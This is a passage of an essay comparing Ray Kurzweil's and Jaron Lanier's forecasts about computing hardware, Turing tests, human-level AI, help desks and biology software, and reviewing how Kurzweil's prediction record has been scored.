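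The RTX 5080, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $999, does about 56 trillion 32-bit or 225 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is only about a third more computing per dollar than in 2020, whereas Kurzweil's yearly doubling would have given 20 times as much. In 16-bit arithmetic, the card is still about 90 times too slow to match Kurzweil's figure. If computing per dollar grew by 30 per cent a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, a card at that price would reach his figure in the early 2040s.

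Kurzweil also expected that by 2020 this computing would be built into people's surroundings, not housed in "rectangular forms" such as notebooks and palmtops. Most people still use laptops and phones. But missing the hardware date did little to delay AI, because companies bought far more than $1,000 of hardware.

Lanier's hardware forecast was more cautious and has held up better. Apple's laptops of early 2000 ran at 400 or 500 megahertz and could do at most about a billion calculations per second. The RTX 5080, a graphics chip, is 56,000 times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic and 225,000 times as fast in 16-bit. Doubling every year and a half for 25 years gives a factor of about 100,000, so graphics chips have roughly kept to Lanier's schedule.

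They can do this only for work that splits into thousands of parallel pieces. A program that must run its steps in order gains much less. The clock in a good laptop now ticks about nine times as fast as in 2000, and the processor does several times as much per tick, so such a program runs perhaps 50 to 100 times faster. A full million-fold gain would give about 10^15 calculations per second, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Lanier asked in 2000 whether a computer like that could really fail to do whatever his brain did.

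### Computing in three dimensions

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to take over as flat chips approached their limits, between about 2011 and 2016. Memory has largely become three-dimensional. Samsung began making flash memory with 24 layers of storage cells in 2013, and manufacturers now stack more than 200. AI processors sit beside stacks of memory chips, and in 2022 AMD began selling desktop processors with an extra layer of memory bonded on top.

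The transistors that do the calculating still mostly lie in a single layer, partly because heat is hard to remove from the middle of a stack. Kurzweil also predicted in his 1999 book that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be in common use by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. Consumer graphics cards have improved slowly since 2020, as one would expect if the next technology in his chain of S-curves were late, although demand from AI companies has also kept prices up.

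### The Loebner Prize

Kurzweil's test for the software was the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to decide which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest based on this test, and Lanier wrote in 2000 that a program would "certainly" win its main cash prize in the coming years.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the Loebner Prize contest ran from 1991 to 2019 and gave a bronze medal to the best program each time. The silver medal, worth $25,000, required a program to fool half the judges. The gold, worth $100,000, also required a robot body. The organisers tried conversations of five to 25 minutes, but no program won either medal.

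Lanier's only optimistic forecast about AI therefore failed, but it was not important to his argument. He thought a win would prove little, since a judge's failure to tell a computer from a person could mean either that the computer had become cleverer or that the human had become "less intelligent, less human-like". Kurzweil did not take the contest seriously either. He had served on its prize committee until most members resigned in a dispute, and he called it a "narrow Turing test" because the conversations kept to set subjects, although the organisers had dropped that restriction in 1995.

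### Turing tests with language models

The first strong results came a few years after the contest ended. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person.

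The persona was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not reliably do better than chance. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones said it was "relatively easy" to prompt such models to pass as human. But a persona can lower the interrogator's expectations, which is close to Lanier's complaint. The chatbot Eugene Goostman did this in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Supporters of its makers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil disagreed and posted a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

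The result was less lopsided when Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with longer, 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Temtsin and colleagues recount that interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 in 41 per cent of its games, still below half. Nobody knows whether the change came from the extra time or the different model.

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got the opposite result. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, which lasted 14 minutes on average. The researchers also ran the comparison Turing proposed, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the interrogator has to say which player is the woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games of this kind, so the model failed badly by Turing's standard.

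The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. Their own data give this little support, because game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right. That result is weak evidence either way, since people chose when to stop and misjudged the computer only once. The model and its instructions may matter more. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers told it to write formally and in no more than two sentences, which is not how students usually chat.

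In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. Judges made the right final decision in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and could not decide in the other three. The model met the standard the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, though, the true success rate of such judges could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds.

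### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has bet on a much stricter version. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the proceeds going to charity. Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

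If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet this second condition only nine times in 16. Even a perfect imitation could therefore lose a trial by bad luck. Kurzweil can partly offset this risk by calling for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

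No published experiment comes close to these conditions. A model that stays convincing for 15 minutes may contradict itself over two hours, and the committee that runs the test can choose judges who know what mistakes to look for. Current models also have to hide abilities no person has, such as answering detailed questions on almost any subject within seconds.

Forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win his Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance in October 2025. Traders on a prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, gave him a 60 per cent chance in July 2025. A related Metaculus question, on when an AI would first pass a long test with well-informed judges, had a median answer of May 2029,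 only a few months before the bet's deadline.

### Human-level software by around 2030

Passing the bet's test would not settle whether the software for human-level intelligence exists. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (August 2026) summarised a *Science* article by Umang Bhatt and co-authors, who want researchers to stop judging AI by how well it imitates or replaces a person. Kurzweil has kept to his date of 2029. According to 이's *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, he told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that human-level AI would certainly arrive by then at the latest, though he admitted that the definition was vague.

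AI systems already do a good deal of what people in 2001 would have called intelligent work, such as the Bun port. But a person usually still chooses the task, and the systems are poor substitutes for an unsupervised employee because they sometimes fail on a single attempt.

Estimates of when AI will reach human level depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the chance that machines could take over every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view. The survey also predates most of the models in this debate, and its dates may now be much too late.

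Kurzweil missed his hardware date by his own measure, but his software date still looks possible. Lanier's view of software implied instead that the hardware would arrive on time and the software late. Kurzweil does not deserve full credit for the software date, because he based it on scanning the brain.

Kurzweil's forecast of a mid-century "singularity" is too vague to test. In 2001 he defined the term as the time when non-biological intelligence dominates the biological kind, but he has not explained how to measure dominance. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that his 2024 book puts the singularity in 2045.

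### Help desks and gene names

Judging by employment figures, Lanier's forecast of a "planet of helpdesks" was far off. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, computer and mathematical occupations made up about 2.3 per cent of American jobs in 2000 and 3.4 per cent in 2023. The share of computer support specialists, who include help desk staff, rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Worldwide, the research company SlashData counted some 47 million software developers in early 2025, a little over 1 per cent of people in work.

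A more generous reading of Lanier's forecast would also count the time ordinary users spend struggling with computers. In 2023 the Danish researchers Morten Hertzum and Kasper Hornbæk reported that people lost between 11 and 20 per cent of their computer time to problems such as crashes, slow systems and features they could not find. That is a lot of unpaid maintenance, but far less than the forecast that it would consume the efforts of almost every living person.

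Lanier's forecast about biology was better. He expected laboratories to build useful databases and programs that could not exchange data, so that "sleep-deprived individual human researchers" would have to carry it between them. He also expected people to adapt to the software because they needed it. Geneticists adapted to Excel in this way. The spreadsheet program reads the gene name MARCH1 as a date and changes it to 1 March. In 2016 Mark Ziemann and colleagues found such errors in about a fifth of the papers they checked that came with Excel gene lists. In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed MARCH1 and other affected genes to avoid the problem, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. In 2023 Microsoft let users switch off the conversion.

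Other parts of biology avoided the trouble by agreeing on formats. When Lanier wrote, the main American, European and Japanese databases of DNA sequences were already exchanging new entries every day. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict protein shapes mainly using data from one public archive, to which laboratories around the world had contributed for decades. AI agents can now write programs that convert one format into another. This is close to what Lanier said was missing, software that is "good at bridging bubbles on its own", although a careful researcher will still check the result.

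### Scoring Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of 147 correct, or 86 per cent. For the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* alone, he counted 102 of 108 correct. His supporters still use the 86 per cent figure, which appears in the full title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a 2026 newsletter by the co-founder of his Singularity University.

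Independent scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results. Nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong had first rated ten randomly chosen statements himself and found five at least partly true.

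He repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers unanimously rated five statements false, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls. They gave high marks to a prediction that privacy would remain a major issue because databases would record people's every move.

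Part of the gap between 86 per cent and 42 per cent comes from how people divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Someone who counted it as a single prediction would have marked it false. This stricter method lowers scores most for long predictions. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only 34 per cent of the time.

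Vague wording also lets a generous judge count more predictions as correct. If a device was on sale in 2009 but few people owned one, Kurzweil may call it common when a volunteer would not. Of the 147 predictions, he gave himself credit for 12 that he rated only "essentially correct". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticized many of his forecasts for having so many loopholes that they were hard to prove wrong. Volunteers also make mistakes, for instance when they don't know that a product exists.

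None of these scores measures how well Kurzweil forecasts compared with anyone else. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, because many of the statements were quite specific. But some were easy, such as the one about local roads, and others are linked, so a single mistake about virtual reality produces several misses. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), but a fair comparison would need another forecaster who had made a similar list in 1999.

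The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made matter more for his argument with Lanier. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded the earlier predictions himself, thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps reached roughly the level Kurzweil had forecast for 2019, though only in the few years before that date. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it fits what happened to Kurzweil's two main dates.

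### Scoring Lanier

Nobody has done a similar exercise for Lanier, and it would be difficult. Kurzweil usually gave a year and often a number, but Lanier's essay contains perhaps five checkable claims about the future of computing, and most of them are conditional or undated.

Lanier's forecast about help desks applies only if Moore's law holds for another twenty or thirty years, so a defender could cite the recent slowdown and argue that the forecast no longer applies. He also predicted that people will carry biological data by hand until "some fabled future time" when software can do it for them, which would be true no matter when that time came. The forecast about the Loebner Prize had no such condition, and it was wrong.

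Lanier's claim about the next fifty years matters most and is the hardest to score, because it is conditional. He said that if past progress was a good guide, computers would not become brilliant engineers in that time. If they do become brilliant engineers by 2050, his sentence will still be true, because past progress will have been a poor guide. Most readers in 2000 probably took it as a prediction, though, and at the halfway point that prediction looks doubtful, since AI agents already port large programs and speed up the training of other models.
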